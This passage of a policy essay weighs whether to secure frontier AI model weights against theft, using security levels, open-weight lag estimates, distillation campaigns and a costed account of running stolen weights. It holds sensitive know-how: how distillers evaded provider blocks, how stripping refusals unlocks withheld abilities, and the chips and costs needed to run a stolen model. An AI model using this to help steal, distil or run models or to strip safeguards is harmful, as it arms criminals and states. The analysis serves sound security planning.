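Karnofsky doubts that protecting weights is the best focus for security. He thinks Anthropic's work on limiting outgoing bandwidth was a reasonable bet, but that the emphasis on weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary improvements that protect against many threats.

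Brundage would put weights first because a company can realistically keep them secret, unlike most algorithmic ideas. He cites the size of the file and the company's ability to restrict the data centre's cables to approved kinds of requests and responses. He compares weights with the private keys that secure internet traffic. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people all over the world depend on them.

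His measure of success is that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it, which falls well short of perfect security. By that measure, a model that a rival could rebuild for $50 million needs less protection than one that would cost it $2 billion. This works for states and companies that could build their own models, but it is less helpful against a terrorist group that could never train one and for which a stolen copy might be the only way to get the capability.

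Some critics argue that protecting weights achieves little if a rival can distil the model instead. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage answered that distilled models still performed worse than the best originals, and that some attackers would want the weights anyway. He would reserve the strictest protection for a few models and let companies balance convenience against security based on how sensitive each model is.

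He also wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing the tools. A single company would risk losing its lead if it adopted a measure that slowed its research by, say, half when its closest competitor was only months behind. One tool he recommends is confidential computing, which at the time could not handle weights as large as those of commercial models. Another is a set of published designs for interfaces that let staff use and adapt a model but not copy it. If such tools added little expense or delay, companies could raise security sooner, and fewer would need to wait for their competitors to do the same.

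### Whether security can keep up

Raising security in steps works only if a company can finish each step before it has a model that needs that level of protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that models gain 10 points a year on a test of some dangerous ability, and that theft becomes dangerous once a model scores 80. If the necessary defences take two years to build, the company must start when its best model scores 60. At 20 points a year, the company would have to start at 40, when the danger would seem remote. At 5 points a year, it could wait until 70.

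A stall therefore makes this approach easier, especially if overall progress slows. If progress continues at its present rate, companies get no more time than they have now, which has not always been enough. In April 2025, OpenAI left its Critical security standard undefined. Sixteen months later, the evidence about Astra arrived over a few days, and the company had to interrupt work and tighten its controls at once.

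Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. It also recognises that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company put into testing them. A thief can also train the stolen copy. A model stolen just below a threshold might therefore cross it later, so a company should set the trigger for weight security some way below the level it considers dangerous.

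Even an early warning may come too late for the measures that take longest to put in place, so a company would have to start preparing for SL4 before any model met the trigger, much as the Task Force proposes for SL5. The middle view is more useful for deciding when to impose the measures that disrupt daily work.

A long stall would also weaken Karnofsky's objection about time. Two years may be too short to build protection against state attackers, but a company with ten years could not make the same objection. The collective action problem would remain, because developers would still compete for customers.

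This approach also depends on who decides that a model has met a trigger. The GovAI commentary on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgement and not specifying who can block a release. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about Anthropic, which largely sets its own goals and assesses its own progress. A developer that must pay for stronger security has an incentive to conclude that it isn't needed yet, and would still have that incentive if AI research automation stalled.

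Developers can also lower security in steps. Google DeepMind may lower a recommended security level if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker protection, which is sensible when anyone can download an equivalent model. But the company may also consider its security adequate if it matches what others use for similar models, even closed ones. If every developer did the same, they could all settle for the weakest protection any of them had adopted.

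## The case that weight theft matters little without fast automated research

Sceptics doubt the middle view's assumption that guarding a dangerous model contains the danger for a useful length of time. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread even without theft, because rival developers build similar models, some of them publish the weights, and any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. A thief therefore gains little more than a head start, which doesn't compound in a stall. Sceptics would rather put the money and talent into protecting the systems attackers might use AI against, such as hospital computers.

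Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals with a certain hacking ability would do $2 billion of damage a year, and that an open-weight model will give it to them in eight months anyway. Better weight security cuts the chance that they steal the ability at the start of those eight months from 10% to 4%. Its value is:

6% × 8/12 × $2 billion = $80 million

Repairing vulnerable systems would save $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years, if it prevented a tenth of the damage, regardless of how the criminals got their model. The repairs could cost 12 times as much as the security and still be better value. But if the open-weight model took five years to arrive, the security would be worth $600 million. If nobody knows how to defend against a danger, security might be the only measure worth paying for.

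### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight releases.

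They argue that such limits cannot last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states and rich companies can afford the training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier. A government would have to watch more and more people to keep restricting a given ability. The limits would also leave the market to a few companies, so one flaw in a popular model would expose every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Governments that relied on the limits would neglect other defences and be unprepared when the limits failed.

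Narayanan and Kapoor want society to prepare for shocks such as a leak of a model's weights. They propose resilience, which means making harm less likely after a shock and less severe if it occurs.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about misuse, a thief also gains less by removing a model's safeguards. A fraudster's request for a persuasive email looks the same as a salesperson's, because only the fraudster's own software connects the email to a list of targets and stolen passwords. They conclude that refusal training slows casual offenders but not determined ones. They prefer defences such as email filters and browser warnings, which work equally well whether the model is rented, downloaded or stolen. They would screen purchases of dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons.

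Phishing is a favourable example for this argument, though, because a request for a phishing email is easier to mistake for honest business than a request for a working attack on a power station. Theft also ends the developer's monitoring, which might have revealed a pattern in requests that look harmless one by one.

Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They point out that nuclear nonproliferation could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. They estimate that the models available to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones. They also argue that society has coped with a similar shock before. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, anyone can download them, and defenders now rely heavily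 on them.

The essay also concedes that attackers had the upper hand for a while in the internet's early days, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. It accepts that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, so restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Resilience also needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at all three. That admission weakens the comparison between spending on weight security and spending on resilience. An AI company that saved $100 million on weight security would be more likely to spend it on chips than on repairing a hospital's network.

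Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that capabilities spread, but only for some of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed an intrusion into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. In 41 tasks that involved attacking part of a web browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, whereas the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

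The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, as a thief would, so the comparison applies well to theft. Criminals can already download models with some of the ability needed to break into badly defended networks, so stealing a closed model would help them far more with writing new browser attacks. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Fixing those would help whether the criminal used a downloaded model or a stolen one.

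These arguments don't justify leaving weights unguarded. Narayanan and Kapoor object to *relying* on nonproliferation, and protecting a company's own servers from theft is a much milder measure than licensing developers or banning open models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise predicts that controls on the spread of AI will become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and it presents adaptation as a complement to those controls. The sceptic's conclusion about weights therefore has to rest on a comparison of costs and benefits like the one above, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such comparisons because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities.

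Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so their argument for resilience doesn't depend on AI being weak or on a stall. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. They take the automation of AI research seriously enough to test for it, and in their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

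If the stall ended, much of the resilience programme would be as useful as before. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and better defences against known threats among the policies that help however AI develops. They say other policies, such as promoting open-weight releases, would help with ordinary AI but could make a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, harder to control. The argument that theft gives only a few months' head start would be much weaker, because the head start would then compound.

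### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also opposes indefinite nonproliferation but puts a high value on delay. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes between two possible policy targets, the frontier, which always takes enormous resources to reach, and a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The first model with that capability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. In a hypothetical example, a cost that started at $100 million and fell by two-thirds a year would be about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four.

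Toner thinks protection against terrorists gets harder every year because it requires restricting access to a fixed capability. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to everyone an "adaptation buffer". In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could build the new model's abilities into security software and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

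Toner favours lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and making limited efforts to delay their spread. Weight security is one way to delay that spread, and Toner describes preventing China from stealing American frontier models as an aim not far from this approach.

How much security the argument supports depends on what defenders do in the time before open-weight models catch up. Suppose open-weight models will match a frontier model's new hacking ability in 12 months, and hospitals need 10 months to prepare. If someone steals and publishes the frontier model after three months, the hospitals face seven months of attacks before they are ready. If the hospitals never prepare, perfect security only postpones the attacks by nine months.

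The effect of a theft on the buffer also depends on the thief. A public leak ends the buffer for everyone, but a spy agency that keeps its copy secret ends it only for its targets. The adaptation argument therefore supports SL3, the level aimed at criminals and insiders, more strongly than SL4, although a copy stolen by a state may also leak.

Toner thinks even well-used buffers may fail if progress is so fast that several new threats, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil arrive within a few years. The argument is not meant to cover AI systems that escape human control, or attempts to slow a rival at the frontier. If the stall ended, using the time well would be more urgent, but we could be less confident that society would adapt in time. The case for guarding weights would be stronger, because each month of delay would be harder to replace.

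### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Some people worry that good security could make things worse. *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, few would pay to train one because nobody would profit from it. If theft were impossible, the first country or company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Better security moves the world towards the second extreme.

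*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) offers a way to make this more exact. It scores the outcomes for a country deciding whether to race, and only the order of the scores matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, or 3 if a decisive lead is doubtful | 1 |

With a 4 in the bottom row, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 3, partly because a rival could catch up by stealing the weights or could sabotage the leader's data centres. Racing then has no advantage over holding back if the rival holds back too. They use this to argue against racing and do not conclude that weights should be easy to steal, but reliable security would push the 3 back towards 4. Theft might also make losing less bad. If it raised the payoff for losing from 0 to above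 1, holding back would be the better choice even if the rival raced.

Investors do not seem to behave this way. Jordan notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building AGI when states could almost certainly have stolen its models. Developers have kept spending heavily with security at or just below SL3, so poor security evidently does not reduce spending much, and better security may not increase it much. Jordan adds that the case for security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse.

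A stall removes most of what remains of the racing argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the race as a contest for enough superiority to dominate everyone else, and a developer is unlikely to gain such a lead unless AI research accelerates. Secure weights would still bring higher profits, which might attract some investment, but ordinary commercial rivalry is far less dangerous than a race for dominance.

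If the stall ended, securing weights could again make winning the race more valuable, but it could also make the leader less hurried. On the forum LessWrong, tlevin imagines a leader whose model automates most AI research and who could reach superintelligence in eight months at full speed. A rival has the same weights and a fifth of the computing power. The leader cannot rule out that the rival will get there in five months, so it has little time for safety work or negotiation. If the rival first had to build an equivalent model, which would take at least 12 months, the leader would have 17 months. These figures are guesses, and a leader might spend the extra year extending its lead.

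Another contributor to the thread, habryka, thinks races get worse when a country cannot tell what its rival has, and would prefer major powers to have access to each other's models. But a country can learn about a rival's model without taking a copy, since inspectors could test it or spies could report what it can do. Habryka notes that the owner might show inspectors a weaker model and hide its best one.

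### Secrecy and concentrated power

Strong security limits who can enter a building, see a model and talk about it, which may exclude people who would have noticed a mistake or an abuse. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* compares a future AGI project to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to work out whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. It predicts that AI developers will face arguments with similar stakes but fewer calculations to settle them, and that the White House will hesitate to consult many outside experts for fear of leaks.

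The worry dates back to at least 1989, when the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy harms a country more than it helps in a long technological rivalry. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, he defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". That definition suggests the main reply, which is that the public hardly ever needs the weights to decide whether a company is behaving responsibly. It needs to know what the company's models can do, how the company tests them and what has gone wrong.

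Computer security offers some support for treating security and secrecy as separate. Hall, Mundahl and Park note in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that security experts have opposed relying on hiding how a system works for decades. A company that protects its weights well should be able to describe much of that protection without weakening it. Weak security can even encourage secrecy. As tlevin observes, a company with a very powerful and poorly guarded model has good reason not to announce it.

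In practice, securing model weights can also reduce outside oversight. Redactions in Anthropic's August 2026 account of its security controls, for example, keep outsiders from judging how serious the gaps are. Isolated networks and staff vetting would reduce the number of possible whistleblowers as well as possible thieves. Requiring developers to publish test results and incidents, and to admit vetted outside auditors, would address part of this problem. Someone would have to design those arrangements along with the security, because a closed facility will not have them by default.

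A separate objection is that power becomes concentrated. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build leading models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. Governments can also exploit this concentration. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and allied governments lost access without warning.

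That order was an export control and had nothing to do with how well Anthropic guarded its weights. Weaker security would not have helped the users who were cut off. Theft gives a model to spy agencies and criminals, who need not share it with independent researchers or small countries. Planned release is a better way to spread access. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes letting developers publish weights once they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Theft bypasses that check. A law that required SL4 of every developer could still concentrate the market, since small companies might be unable to afford it. A rule that applied only to the most dangerous models would exclude fewer small companies.

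The objections about secrecy and power hold with or without a stall. During a stall, hidden misconduct might mean a concealed accident or a biased product used by millions. If automated research took off in secret, a handful of people could gain control of the world's fastest-improving technology before any outsider knew. But a theft would also do the most damage then, so independent oversight would have to be in place before the strictest security was.

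## How long a stolen model keeps its value

A stolen model's useful life ends when the thief could have got an equally capable model another way. The thief might train its own, download an open-weight model, copy the original model's abilities through an ordinary account, or learn the developer's methods from people who know them. The case for SL4 during a stall depends on this useful life being long enough to justify the expense, and sceptics expect it to be a few months at most.

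### Dividing the gap by the speed

Suppose a single score measures what a model can do. Then:

useful life = capability gap ÷ closing speed

The capability gap is how much more capable the stolen model is than the thief's best alternative on the day of the theft. The closing speed is how fast that alternative improves. The victim's later progress does not matter, because the stolen copy does not improve with the original.

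The table works this out for a leading developer that is 12 points ahead of its followers. All the figures are illustrations.

| Case | Leader gains per month | Followers gain per month | Useful life of a model stolen today | Useful life of the leader's best model stolen in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's trend | 2 points | 2 points | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months |
| Stall in which everyone slows | 1 point | 1 point | 12 ÷ 1 = 12 months | 12 ÷ 1 = 12 months |
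| Stall in which followers catch up | 1 point | 2 points | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 months |

If every developer slows and the leader keeps its lead, a stolen model stays useful for twice as long as it does today. If only the leader slows, its lead shrinks by a point a month, and after a year its models are no longer worth stealing.

The thief's advantage also shrinks over the stolen model's useful life. If it falls steadily from 12 points to zero, the total advantage is half the initial gap multiplied by the useful life in months. This is 36 point-months on today's trend and 72 if everyone slows. If followers catch up, a theft today still yields 36 point-months, but one in six months yields only 9.

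A stolen automated researcher would not lose its value this way, because it would speed up the thief's own progress. Suppose the theft immediately puts the thief 12 points ahead of where it would otherwise be, and raises its progress from 2 points a month to 4. Its advantage from the theft would grow to 24 points after six months and 36 after a year. A stall removes this feedback, but it can also double how long an ordinary stolen model is worth having, so it does not make every theft less valuable.

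A state that can steal models repeatedly doesn't need any one of them to keep its value for long. On today's trend, it would have to steal a new model every six months to stay ahead of what it could get without stealing. If everyone slowed down, once a year would be enough.

Real abilities do not rise along a single line. A model that can almost write a working attack on a web browser is of little use for attacking one. A small gap can therefore be very valuable to a thief if it includes the point at which the attacks start working.

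### What the open-weight lag measures

The closest existing proxy for a stolen model's useful life is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download. Criminals' best alternative to stealing a model is usually to use an open-weight one. For China's developers, who publish many of their strongest models, the lag is a rough upper limit on how far they are behind the public frontier.

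The lag is the time since the leader passed the followers' present score, while a stolen model's useful life is the time followers will take to match it. The two are equal only while followers improve as fast as the leaders did. If everyone slows, the lag on the day of the slowdown is still six months, because the leader was gaining 2 points a month before then. But a model stolen that day would last 12 months, because followers would take that long to close the 12-point gap. Early in such a stall, published lags would therefore understate the value of theft.

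*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It measures each major open-weight release's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

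These figures show that a thief's gain depends on luck. The lag grows each day until a strong open-weight model comes out, then drops, so someone who steals an equivalent model a week before that release may gain only a week's lead.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, averaged over these fluctuations. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. This method favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

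CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag in May 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

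CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of many models on many tasks, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag had appeared to be about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. A thief wants the model for real work, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what theft would add.

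Epoch's data also allow a rough estimate of useful life. On its index, the best open-weight score rose from 146.5 in December 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, open-weight models would take about seven months to gain 8 points, the average gap to the closed frontier. Starting the calculation in July 2025, when the best open-weight model scored 145.8, gives 0.65 points a month and a useful life of about a year. Each score is uncertain by several points, so both estimates are imprecise, but both are well above the four-month lag.

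All of these estimates compare public models, but a thief inside a developer's network would look for the best model there, which might be unreleased, like Anthropic's Model 2. If a company typically keeps a model for three months before release, a thief who takes it on the first day gains three months on top of the useful life calculated from public models.

### The lag in hacking

Overall scores can hide a lead in the abilities that matter most to an attacker, so several groups have measured hacking separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Lyptus Research rated 291 tasks by how long they would take a person, The Decoder reports. Epoch AI combined many hacking benchmarks into one score, and its *Open-weight models* page gives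 the latest result.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general, 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

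The estimates are close, given how different the groups' methods were. UK AISI treats its result on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. A model may also stall partway through such an attack because it can't sustain a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

Lyptus's figures suggest that someone who steals the best closed model can attempt hacking tasks about twice as long as someone who downloads the best open one. The length of task that the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models lag by the same 5.7 months. Extra computing might make up some of the difference. With five times as many tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. If open-weight models respond as well, a criminal could spend more on running one instead of stealing a closed model.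 Open-weight models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models.

The average lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to a model that is far ahead of the trend. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. UK AISI warned that the narrowing lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat jumps of this size.

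In July, Chinese developers looked as though they might take a long time to catch up with American ones. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

Its successor closed much of that gap within months. In October, The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that the new model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The new model would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from its training. If that test is comparable to the July test, an open-weight model passed the July average of the best American models less than four months later. A copy of Mythos Preview stolen in April would then have kept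 much of its advantage for about seven months rather than 11 to 14.

One test isn't conclusive, and the closed models have also improved since July. But Epoch also reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Although finding a new flaw is harder than working backwards from a fix, an attacker who wanted a model for this kind of browser attack no longer needed to steal one.

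### Distillation as a substitute for theft

Open-weight developers catch up partly through distillation. They train their own models on a stronger model's answers and sometimes on its intermediate reasoning, which shows how to reach an answer.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another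 route when a provider blocked them.

Billions of tokens cost little compared with a training run. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, while Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train. Distillation costs more than the tokens alone, because a company must also train its own model on the answers. But the agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost, which is much of what a thief would hope to gain from stolen weights.

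Anthropic has also caught people distilling its strongest models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from espionage to fraud, that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it was illicit distillation. The joint advisory separately alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

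In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The American agencies agree that it has legitimate uses. They object to companies evading regional restrictions and breaking the terms of service, which is a real complaint but a different one from stealing model weights.

It is less certain how much of China's progress depends on distillation. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reached a similar view in November, adding that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. But the number of tokens extracted doesn't show how much ability the models gained from them. The advisory is also confused in at least one place, where it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek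 distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. According to Reuters, two people familiar with Chinese developers considered distillation one factor among several. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Z.AI's recent model in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the simplest explanation for the company's success is that it is very good at its work, having built language models since 2021.

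Distillation can copy only what appears in the stronger model's answers. If a developer's safeguards stop a model from writing attacks, a company that distils it gets refusals instead of examples. Kimi K3 fits this explanation. By Raschka's measure, it was only 95 days behind overall when its weights came out, yet it did much worse than the leading models at writing attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. A thief with the weights could remove the refusals and have the withheld abilities immediately. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later score shows that a determined developer can acquire these abilities without stealing weights, though it had to do more than copy a safeguarded model's answers.

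If developers make distillation harder, stolen weights will stay useful for longer. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. If a lag of six months grew to nine and stayed there, a stolen model would stay useful 50% longer. The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm legitimate customers mistaken for distillers.

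### Ideas that leave with people

A rival can also catch up by learning the techniques the leader uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to these techniques and lists 44 ways to obtain them, compared with 38 for weights. Many need no hacking. An employee might reveal a technique in a casual conversation or a conference talk, or leave it visible on a screen. The experts RAND consulted rated spying through people, and other risks from staff and poor procedures, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

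A good idea can be passed on in a short conversation, so bandwidth limits do little to contain it. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. RAND defines five security levels for insights, matching those for weights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. The top two might restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to, and RAND expects them to disrupt daily work more than the same levels do for weights.

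A leaked idea affects how fast a rival closes the gap more than it affects the size of the gap. If a rival gaining 2 points a month learns techniques that raise its pace to 3, it closes a 12-point gap in four months instead of six. It can also use the techniques in later models, and the advantage lasts until it would have discovered them itself or someone publishes them. Ideas that save computing power would be especially useful to developers short of chips, such as those in China. If the stall came from a shortage of new ideas, each unpublished idea would probably stay valuable for longer, as a stolen model would.

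Guarding weights also protects some of these insights, since a thief can work out some of the techniques from the weights. RAND treats suitable protection for weights as a starting point for protecting insights, but it does not require the same security level for both. A developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights.

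### When to guard the weights anyway

Whether a company should pay to prevent theft while the other routes stay open depends on how much more a thief could gain by stealing the weights than by using those routes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival is 12 points behind and gains 1 point a month from its own research and 1 point from distillation. Suppose also that better security cuts its chance of stealing the weights from 30% to 5%.

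| | Useful life | Total advantage from a theft | Expected advantage that security prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation continues | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months | ½ × 12 × 6 = 36 point-months | 25% × 36 = 9 |
| Developers stop distillation | 12 ÷ 1 = 12 months | ½ × 12 × 12 = 72 point-months | 25% × 72 = 18 |

In this example, guarding the weights alone achieves half as much as it would if distillation had stopped, which weakens the case for expensive protection but does not destroy it. The table also suggests that weight security should improve before account controls do, or at the same time. A company that stops distillation but leaves its weights poorly guarded doubles the reward for stealing them, which is one reason Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive.

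The case for guarding weights alone is weakest for a model that anyone can use through an account, that refuses few of the requests a thief would make, and that open-weight developers will match in three months. SL3 would still make sense for such a model because it keeps out criminals and protects the company's business. Paying for SL4 as well seems hard to justify unless a state could do something very damaging in those three months.

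The case for securing weights is much stronger when a model has dangerous abilities that its safeguards withhold from customers, especially if the model is unreleased or far ahead of the trend. A thief could not get those abilities by distillation, and the measured lags would understate how long the thief kept them to itself. Mythos Preview was such a model in April 2026, although its lead in hacking may have lasted only about seven months.

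A company needs strict protection for each model only until rivals and open-weight developers match it. At the present pace, that seems to take several months to a year. If progress slowed for everyone, each model would need guarding for longer, but the company would have fewer new models to guard and more time to build its defences.

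## What a thief could do with stolen weights

Until rivals and open-weight developers catch up, a thief who can run a stolen model can use it for anything it is capable of. The added harm depends on who the thief is and how much they could already do with a rented or downloaded model.

### Running the model

A thief needs specialised chips, engineers who can make the model work on them, and some further training if the model refuses their requests. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the best guide to the hardware is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each:

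2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The chipmaker AMD puts the actual file at about 1.56 terabytes. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions from the developers of a popular program for running models, estimates that the model needs at least 1,680 gigabytes in all. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes:

1,680 ÷ 141 = 11.9

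Twelve H200s would therefore be just enough, but they usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a thief would need two servers, or 16 chips. Eight of the newest chips are enough, and AMD's engineers ran the model on a single eight-chip server.

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement for the model, recommends running it on 64 or more chips. That recommendation is meant for efficiency, which matters to a company with many customers, but a thief who wants one working copy can manage with far fewer.

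At an illustrative price of $4 per chip per hour, renting 16 chips would cost about $1,500 a day, and renting 64 would cost about $2.2 million a year.

| Thief | Resources | What they could run |
|---|---|---|
| Small team | $50,000 | One copy on 16 chips for about a month |
| Criminal group | $2 million | A 64-chip cluster for almost 11 months |
| State | 10,000 chips of its own | About 156 such clusters at once |

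A closed model might need more GPUs. If a developer stored 2.8 trillion weights in 16 bits each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, and a thief would need 40 H200s just to hold them. The thief could compress the weights, but the model might then perform worse.

The cost of the engineering is harder to estimate. Moonshot wrote code to help others run Kimi K3, and vLLM publishes separate settings for different chips, along with a warning that the model sometimes produces commands in the wrong format. Someone who steals a closed model gets no such help and has to write their own software unless they also steal the developer's. A state has people who can do this, and a rich criminal group could hire them. A small team would struggle, but it would be even less likely to steal the weights. It would benefit mainly if someone else published them and other people worked out how to run the model.

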